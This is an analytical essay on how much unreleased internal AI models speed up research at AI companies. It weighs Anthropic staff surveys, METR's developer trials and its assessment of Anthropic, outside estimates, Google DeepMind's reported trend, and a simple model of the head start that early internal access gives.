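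In its April system card, Anthropic reported a geometric mean of about 4x, with a wide spread of answers. It didn't give the number of respondents, but the figure may come from the same poll. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product. If two employees report 2x and a third reports 16x, the product is 64 and the geometric mean is 4x. The ordinary average would be 6.7x, and the median would be 2x.

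A geometric mean suits multipliers because a doubling and a halving cancel out. It also reduces the influence of one very high answer but doesn't remove it. In the example, most people reported only half of the headline figure. The median in Anthropic's March poll was also about 4x, so if both figures come from the same answers, a few very high answers can't explain the result.

Staff can evidently believe that a model makes them several times faster without believing that it could do a junior colleague's job. In a separate survey of 18 employees, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The weaknesses staff listed included managing ambiguous week-long tasks, judging which ideas were good and checking its own work.

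In their early weeks with Mythos Preview, staff also claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. The March poll dates from roughly the same weeks, so similar enthusiasm may have inflated the answers.

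The highest figure is from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which reports that Anthropic staff informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. Cotra doesn't give the sample size, the question staff were asked, or the name of the model. Staff were by then using models well beyond Mythos Preview, so their uplift has probably increased since March, but a threefold rise in informal estimates is weak evidence that their speed tripled. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published the day before Cotra's article, also drew on employee surveys and about 15 interviews, according to Lorica, so Anthropic may have better figures internally.

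### How far to trust the answers

In May 2026, METR criticised the way Anthropic surveyed its staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the 16-person survey on Opus 4.6, and expressly not Mythos Preview. The most important question in that survey was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR raised four problems with it:

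- Sixteen responses were too few to be strong evidence.
- The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 45%.
- The title named the risk level that the survey was meant to help rule out, and one heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic sent follow-up questions only to the five people whose answers implied a more capable model. One of them never answered directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no.

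The last two problems would make a model look weaker than it is. METR's other doubt was about calibration, meaning how well people's estimates match reality. For questions about speed, poor calibration may make a model look stronger than it is. In METR's first trial of AI tools, developers misjudged even whether the tools had made them faster or slower.

The March poll was better on some of these points because it had eight times as many respondents and asked about projects they would have worked on regardless. But the larger sample would not correct an error that most respondents shared.

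METR's own survey has a similar weakness. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent thought that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from 1.3x a year earlier (METR, 2026). The median estimate for speed was higher, at about 3x. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial and knowing about the bias made them more cautious.

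Lifland and colleagues argue that surveys can reveal a trend even if staff overestimate their uplift, as long as they overestimate by about the same amount each time. They track the uplift minus one, which is the extra work staff get done with AI. It rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, a twelvefold increase, or more than three doublings. The questions and the people surveyed must also be comparable. Staff excitement about a new model could easily make them overestimate by more.

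### METR's trials with outside developers

A controlled trial measures speed without relying on people's impressions of it. METR ran the first one between February and June 2025, with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. Each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the result is mostly of historical interest, but it is still good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed.

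METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Each developer described a task before learning whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long it took.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | about 1.2x |
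| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | about 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

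METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by not taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record the time for each task, because they worked on something else while they waited.

The missing data could change the estimate a lot. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and raises it to about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, which is still far below 4x. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit of AI had grown since early 2025.

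The trials may understate the effect of internal models because the developers had public tools from 2025, which were much weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff also have more practice with Claude and can connect it to the company's systems.

The trials could be misleading in other ways. AI has less to add for someone who has maintained a large program for years and knows it very well, whereas a researcher often writes small programs for a single experiment. But a researcher may also have to wait for chips or results, and faster coding doesn't shorten the wait. Simply scaling up METR's figures therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate for a company like Anthropic.

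### Outside estimates

Several outsiders have tried to estimate how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published two sets of figures in April 2026, the first in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the second in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, soon after. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based an estimate on the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce.

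| Estimate by | Period | Work covered | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Start of 2026 | Research engineering | 1.4x |
| Greenblatt | Start of April 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x |
| Greenblatt | April 2026, after the announcement | Research engineering at Anthropic | 1.75x |
| Greenblatt | April 2026, after the announcement | All technical work at Anthropic | 1.55x |
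| Kwa | April to June 2026 | Research at Anthropic | 2.5x |
| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Coding | 2x |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Research at Anthropic | about 10x |

Greenblatt's figures are low-confidence guesses, but there is a good reason they are so far below the survey results. People estimating their uplift tend to ask how much longer their current work would take without AI, and Greenblatt thinks the answer could be anywhere from 3x to 20x. This question overstates the gain because people now do more of the things AI is good at. Suppose an engineer has an agent build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The task went 20 times faster, but if the engineer would never have bothered to build it by hand, the company didn't gain 20 hours of useful work.

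Greenblatt therefore asks how much faster staff would have to do everything, including thinking and attending meetings, for the company to be as well off without AI as with it. The March poll partly addressed this problem by covering only projects that staff would have worked on anyway. But people can also change which tasks they do within a project. The benefit of AI is also reduced because the code it writes is often sloppier, and sometimes nobody understands it well.

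In early April, Greenblatt thought Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up than OpenAI, and that both were well ahead of Google DeepMind. He attributed this to differences in the quality of the companies' models and how well their staff had adapted to them. Google DeepMind's models were weaker at coding and at working as agents, although its staff might have been using Anthropic's models under a computing deal. Greenblatt also thought it possible that Anthropic's public models were better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones, in which case some of Anthropic's customers were gaining more from AI than OpenAI's own staff.

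Kwa's estimate starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per person per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that writing code took about half of a researcher's time before AI. If nothing else improved, a standard economic model then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x. This result hardly changes when Kwa varies how easily coding can substitute for other work, but it falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up important code less than routine code.

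The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the count of lines of code. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, a figure near the middle of that range, the real increase in output is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's uplift drops to roughly 2x. Staff may also write more code that isn't much needed. But Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, and others at METR disagree.

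Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, reasons backwards from the company's progress. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models improve.
2. Part of that improvement comes from bigger training runs, so the methods for building models must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times.
3. Better methods depend about equally on labour and on computing power for experiments. With no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
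4. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10x by now.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and notes that it fits the staff's 12x surprisingly well. But the estimate assumes that AI doubled the pace of progress, so it can't be evidence that faster staff caused the doubling. Small changes in the steps also change the result a lot. For example, a speed-up of two in the third step implies 4x, while a speed-up of three implies 9x.

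### The new model against the best released one

When Anthropic's employees got Mythos Preview in February 2026, customers already had Claude Opus 4.6. If an engineer was 4x faster with Mythos Preview than with no AI, but would have been 2.5x faster with Opus 4.6, the unreleased model made that engineer only 1.6x faster than a customer of equal skill.

Those are the results of the two surveys, but dividing one by the other gives only a rough answer. The surveys had different respondents, and Anthropic reported an ordinary mean for Opus 4.6 and a geometric mean for Mythos Preview. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary one, so using it for both models would make the ratio larger than 1.6. The true ratio could be smaller if greater excitement about the newer model raised staff's estimates.

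Greenblatt's estimates imply a smaller difference. The uplift for research engineering rose from 1.4x at the start of 2026 to 1.75x after the announcement of Mythos Preview, a ratio of 1.25. The model alone may account for less than that, because Greenblatt attributes part of the growth to better tools and more practice.

Code output gives a third clue. According to Kwa, each person at Anthropic produced 2.5 times the old amount of code in the last quarter of 2025, when they probably had Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 5.8 times the old amount in the first quarter of 2026. Applying Kwa's square-root rule to the increase from 2.5 to 5.8 gives a ratio of about 1.5. But staff had Mythos Preview for only 36 of that quarter's 90 days, so either much of the increase came from something else, or output rose very steeply in the last five weeks. Weekly figures, which Anthropic presumably has, would help settle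 this.

Some tests compare the two models without any staff involved. In one, outside testers gave each model a machine learning problem whose unpublished solution depended on five insights. Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find those four. In another test, the models had to make a small training program run faster. Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 52x, and Opus 4.6 achieved 34x. Both problems were well defined and easy to check, unlike much of a researcher's work, so these results could exaggerate the difference between the models when staff use them.

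Together, these clues suggest that Mythos Preview made staff perhaps 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast as Opus 4.6 would have. A job that took five days with the public model would take three or four with the unreleased one. The range is based on guesses and mismatched surveys, and it covers only one pair of models from one company. A similar comparison isn't possible for November 2026, because there is no figure for the best public model of the time to set against the informal 12x.

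### A test that would measure the difference

A company could measure how much faster its staff work with an unreleased model by running a randomised trial. Each engineer would describe a task before starting it, and a computer would randomly assign either the unreleased model or the best one on sale. Both models would run in the same coding tool, with the same access to internal systems and the same budget of inference compute. The tool would hide the model's name, although experienced users might guess it. The company would count all the time people spent on the task, including checking and fixing the work, until it passed review by someone who didn't know which model was used.

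This would avoid much of METR's missing-data problem, since nobody would have to work without AI. Some people might still save their hardest tasks for the new model, so the company would have to include everyone's work automatically rather than let them choose which tasks to submit.

The trial wouldn't need to be very large. METR's interval for its new recruits was 24 percentage points wide. With a similar interval, a 20% time saving (a 1.25x speedup) would be clearly different from zero. If the 130 people in Anthropic's poll did ten tasks each, the trial would have 1,300 tasks, well over METR's total, and might fit into the six weeks before a release like Mythos Preview's. The company would lose some time because staff would do half of the tasks with a weaker model.

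Timing single tasks would miss projects that people attempt only because they have the better model. To capture those, the company could give whole teams one model or the other for several weeks and compare what they achieved. METR is considering a similar design for its own studies, in which each developer uses AI for all of their work or none of it, but expects less precise results from the same number of people.

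An easier option is to use records that companies already have. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven METR employees would have taken an engineer without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people spent gave savings of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. Anthropic could do the same for sessions with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but it would have to match the tasks carefully, because people tend to give a better model harder work.

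## Has early access sped up a company's progress as a whole?

METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and guesses that AI now accounts for most of the increase. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly. Both findings cover all AI assistance, including from models that customers could also use, so neither measures the benefit of having a model early.

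### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented" and saying that it included Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and forecasts for a future model. Lorica points out that the team did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or its unreleased models.

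METR took no payment for the work. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

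The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

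Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so outsiders can't assume the private evidence would settle the matter.

### The trend before and after October 2025

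The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), which redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year for the earlier period.

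| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row casts the most doubt on any firm number, because at 1.1 times Anthropic would hardly have sped up at all. The choice of method therefore matters at least as much as the statistical error within any one method. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the overall judgement of about two times to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous.

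METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration comes from later figures catching up with its true level. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the others are a poor comparison and the 1.9 would still be valid. The figure would also drop if Anthropic had sped up more than its rivals.

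It is also unclear whether scores began rising faster or jumped once and then rose at their earlier pace. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from that spring, suggested that Anthropic might have trained it with more computing power than usual, as the first of a new and larger class of model. If so, progress could have slowed towards its old pace afterwards. The analysis also raised the possibility that Anthropic's internal tests made its own models look better than they were.

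dprkay agrees with METR that a jump alone can't explain the later scores, but finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has still sped up a lot, but some of the gain since October 2025 happened once and won't repeat. METR, for its part, is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

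All these figures are based on scores on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, so fewer hard questions remain to distinguish the newest models. METR is also uncertain how closely the scores track ability in messier work.

### How much of the acceleration was AI

METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons behind it. Outsiders can see that the scores rose faster, but they largely can't verify the cause.

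The guess applies to the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. A new method that people discover can speed up progress, as AI assistance can. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in 2024, before AI was writing much of any company's code.

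If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the speed of progress, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides the speed-up between AI and other causes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use 1.7 for their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

AI has apparently had this effect while still working mostly as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. That finding is especially hard for outsiders to assess because the details about bottlenecks are redacted.

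### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic's public position changed a good deal in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it. That possibility is now the main point of dispute.

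In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic still credited human research with the gains it could identify. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, offers weak support for this. Anthropic placed it only about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 might have been further above the trend if early use of Mythos Preview had quickly improved everything Anthropic built. The support is weak because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model, and much of the work on it may have been finished before staff had Mythos Preview.

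In August 2026, Anthropic said in its second risk report that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, observed that the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between strong models.

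Anthropic was less definite in the private version that METR read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

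The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it probably led most readers to imagine a smaller number, perhaps 1.3 or 1.5. In its review, METR agreed that the models available on 15 July posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates were closer to METR's figure. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before Mowshowitz's article of 9 November, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for a newer Haiku model estimated about 1.7 times. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

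To meet that threshold, according to Cotra, Anthropic must see, or expect, overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automation, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. By METR's numbers, progress has doubled and AI is probably the main reason, but AI alone accounts for less than a doubling. Whether that meets the second condition depends on how strictly one reads it.

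These statements use different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when staff already had some help from AI. Twice that pace would therefore be somewhat more than twice the pace without AI. The August report also covered models up to mid-July, while METR's assessment describes October, so some of the change from "not yet" to "about two" may be real progress made in those three months.

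### Why doubling progress takes far more than double the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Cotra's derivation of how much more begins with compute multipliers. These are improvements in method that get more out of the same training compute. A new training technique that reaches a given score with half the usual computing power is a multiplier of two. A model's overall ability then depends on what Cotra calls effective compute:

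effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute

Suppose that training compute and the efficiency of training methods each used to triple every year, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grew ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples, methods have to become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of improvement at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers must improve methods three times as fast.

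The factor is 3 if methods contributed half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they contributed two-thirds, which matches the range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also can't find compute multipliers by thinking alone. To learn whether a new technique works, they usually have to train one model with it and one without it, and then repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because many ideas that help small models do nothing for big ones. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

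speed of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives Cotra's range of 4x to 9x. The same calculation gives very different ranges for other speed-ups. The lower figure in each range assumes that methods contributed two-thirds of earlier progress, and the higher figure assumes half.

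| Overall speed-up due to AI | Speed-up needed in compute multipliers | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1x to 2.6x |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2x to 5.8x |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3x to 9x |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16x to 25x |

METR said it would not be surprised if the overall speed-up were as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x. If AI caused all of the speed-up, the labour uplift behind it could be anywhere from about 2x to 25x. The low end fits outsiders' modest estimates of how much faster staff work with AI, while the high end is more than even Anthropic's staff have informally claimed.

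The most fragile step is squaring the speedup to estimate the labour required. It assumes that labour and compute have equal weight, though a slightly different weight changes the answer only slightly. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, tripling the speed takes 7.4 times the labour instead of nine. But Anthropic's April figures were much more pessimistic, implying that doubling the speed of progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x. On those figures, the 12x that staff now report informally would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast. So either Anthropic underestimated in April how much extra labour helps, or AI's contribution is smaller than METR thinks.

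Cotra's formula also assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though at a worsening rate. If labour is a poorer substitute than that, there could be a limit to how much speed it can add. In a standard alternative formula, where the two inputs are still equally important but half as easy to substitute (an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 1), even unlimited labour could only double the speed at which researchers find multipliers. A speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would then require more computing power.

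Anthropic may well have had more chips for experiments than the derivation assumes. If its experiment compute had grown to twice what the old trend predicted, tripling the speed would have taken 4.5 times the labour, half the earlier figure. METR is confident that growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks the compute used for research explains much of it.

The last step, from 4x–9x to about 10x, accounts for discoveries getting harder to make. Companies used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress is twice as fast, they use up the easy ideas sooner, but hiring continues at about its old rate, so AI has to supply a growing amount of extra labour to maintain the new speed. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

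Cotra doubts that hiring more people, however many, could have sped up Anthropic's research this much, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI was writing most of the company's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

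Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. If research keeps getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its usual pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, by dividing the same year's progress among more releases. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. The interview remark is weaker evidence than the measured trend because it includes no figures, but it is more recent.

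One possible reason Google's findings differ from METR's findings about Anthropic is that Google's staff gained less from AI, as Greenblatt believed in April. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This can't be compared directly with Google's 88%, because Anthropic used its own models to judge who led the work, whereas Google counted the code changes that involved a person.

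Google may also have sped up too little for its index to detect. If its staff were working 1.5 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula would predict progress about 1.25 times as fast. METR's confidence interval for Anthropic runs from about 20% below the estimate to nearly 50% above it. If Google's index is similarly uncertain, Google might have reported "no significant speed-up" even if AI had made its progress 1.25 times as fast.

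The companies might also be at different stages. In April, Anthropic had one model, Mythos Preview, well above its trend and attributed this mainly to causes other than AI. Google's explanation for Gemini 4 Argon is similar. Anthropic's steeper trend became hard to dismiss only after several more models, some of them unreleased. Google's explanation will look right if its next few models return to its old trend, but if they also score above it, the October report will look like it came too early to show a steeper trend.

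Google described its own progress using its own index, while METR, an outside group, examined Anthropic, though Anthropic chose which evidence METR could publish. Anthropic's later statements are at least consistent with METR's conclusion, whereas Google's report and Kavukcuoglu's remark suggest different conclusions. The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is therefore stronger than the evidence against one at Google, though one company could have a large speed-up without the other having a similar one.

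### Having a model early and having it at all

If Anthropic had released every model on the day its staff received it, staff could have done the same research with the same models, and METR might still have found that the company's progress had doubled. But customers and rivals would have had those models too, so Anthropic would have had no head start from early access.

The timing is one reason to doubt that early access explains most of the acceleration. METR's faster period begins in October 2025, about four months before Anthropic's staff received Mythos Preview, so that model could not have raised the pace in those months. The later models may account for much of the steeper trend, but their scores also reflect months of work with models that were already on sale.

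The internal models were sometimes only slightly ahead of public ones. dprkay points out that on METR's graph, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each share a date with a public model and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes the matching dates to mean that each pair came from the same pretrained model. Model 4 had a larger lead over Claude Opus 5.5, about four points, or seven weeks. All of these leads are much smaller than the extra year of progress Anthropic appears to have made since October 2025.

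A small lead on benchmarks could still matter if the internal model could finish research tasks that the public one kept failing. Testing this would require comparing how quickly Anthropic found compute multipliers in periods when its internal model was far ahead of the public one and in periods when the two were nearly equal. The comparison would have to allow for a delay, since an improvement that staff make with a new model may not reach a finished product for months. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might have helped with this, but Anthropic redacted them.

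## How large is the head start, and over whom?

A company that used each new model for two months before release would have gained about one extra month of research progress between May and November 2026. With six months of early use, it would have gained about two and a half months. These figures come from an illustrative calculation, since nobody has measured a head start directly. They compare the company with an otherwise identical one whose staff must wait for each release. The company would have gained nothing over a rival with equally good internal models.

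### The cost of waiting for release

Let s(t) be the factor by which a company's newest model speeds up its progress at time t. If s is 1, AI adds nothing. If s is 1.5, the company makes as much progress in each calendar month as it would in a month and a half at the reference rate.

Let G be the release gap. If staff had to wait for release, their best model at time t would be the one that was new G months earlier, and the company would progress at s(t − G). The difference between the two speeds is what early access adds at that moment:

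head start over a period = sum of [s(t) − s(t − G)] over the period

For example, if the internal model speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5 and the public one by a factor of 1.3, the company gains 0.2 months of progress that month, or about six days.

The head start is zero if newer models are no better at research than older ones. This holds even if AI has tripled the company's speed, because the public model would triple it too. If s rises steadily, the head start is the gap multiplied by the total rise in s over the period.

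### An example from May to November 2026

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In one version of their forecast, they also assume a multiplier of 1.2 for May. If the multiplier rose evenly between those dates, it was rising at a rate of 0.5 every six months.

With a two-month gap, the head start is 2 × 0.5, or one month. With a six-month gap, it is about 2.5 months if s never falls below 1. The company makes 8.7 months of progress over the half-year, because s averages 1.45. With models six months older, it would spend 3.6 months at a speed of 1 and 2.4 months at an average of 1.1, and make only 6.2 months of progress. Multiplying the six-month gap by 0.5 would give three months, but that assumes s was below 1 in the previous winter, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

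| Release gap | Progress if staff wait | Head start | Time needed to make that progress at November's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.2 months | 0.5 months | 9 days |
| 2 months | 7.7 months | 1.0 months | 18 days |
| 3.5 months | 7.0 months | 1.7 months | 30 days |
| 6 months | 6.2 months | 2.5 months | 44 days |
| No AI at all | 6.0 months | 2.7 months | 48 days |

In this example, AI added only 2.7 months of progress in total, so no release gap could give a larger head start than that. A six-month gap accounts for nearly all of those 2.7 months, because a model from the previous winter would have helped little. The figures in the last column are smaller than the head start because the company is moving faster by November, so a rival moving at the same speed could make up one month of progress in 18 days.

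The example depends on several assumptions:

- s rises evenly, and had been rising at the same rate before May.
- All of the acceleration comes from the newest model, and none from better tools or more practice.
- Every model has the same release gap.
- The company that waits has the same staff, chips and ideas.
- Falling behind doesn't delay that company's own next model.

In 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was plausibly about two months ahead of its best public model. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the two day by day from late February to late September, using METR's chart. The internal model led by an average of about 5 points on the AECI, or 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when customers lost access to Fable 5. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, 5 points is about 63 days of progress. Some of the later internal models led by less than two points,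 so much of the average probably comes from the months when staff had Mythos Preview and customers had no comparable model.

The value of s is less certain than the length of the gap. If AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration and s was still 1.2 in May, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean that a two-month gap gives a head start of 0.2 to 3.3 months. Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. If s reached only 1.5 in November, a two-month gap would give a head start of 0.6 months.

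Staff productivity provides a rough check on the table's 3.5-month row. Mythos Preview probably made Anthropic's staff 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast as the best public Claude model would have. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up progress by 13% to 30%, adding 14 to 31 days of progress over the 105 days before customers got a comparable model. With the much smaller exponent implied by Anthropic's own figures, the gain would be only five to ten days. The table's row works out at about 30 days of progress for every 105 days, near the top of the 14-to-31-day range.

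*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a larger estimate from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex. He said that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He also said that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months. Those plans were for launches at the company's developer conference, and a product can need a lot of programming without needing many experiments, so his claim doesn't mean that OpenAI's models improved by an extra six months. Sottiaux also had a product to promote.

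OpenAI has also reported that, by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since January 2025. But the figures don't show how many of those experiments would have happened with the best public model.

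### How an early start compounds

A company that is a month ahead in its research can finish its next model sooner, and that model then speeds up the following round. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the company that waits still gets its own new models on the original dates.

To include compounding, suppose s depends on how much progress a company has made so far, and still rises from 1.2 to 1.7 over the half-year for a company that doesn't wait. A company that waits now falls behind both by using each model late and by building the next one late. With a two-month gap, compounding makes the head start only about 7% larger after six months. If the same relationship held for a full year, the head start would be 2.8 months instead of 2.3, more than a fifth larger. Compounding therefore matters little over a single release gap but much more over several generations of models.

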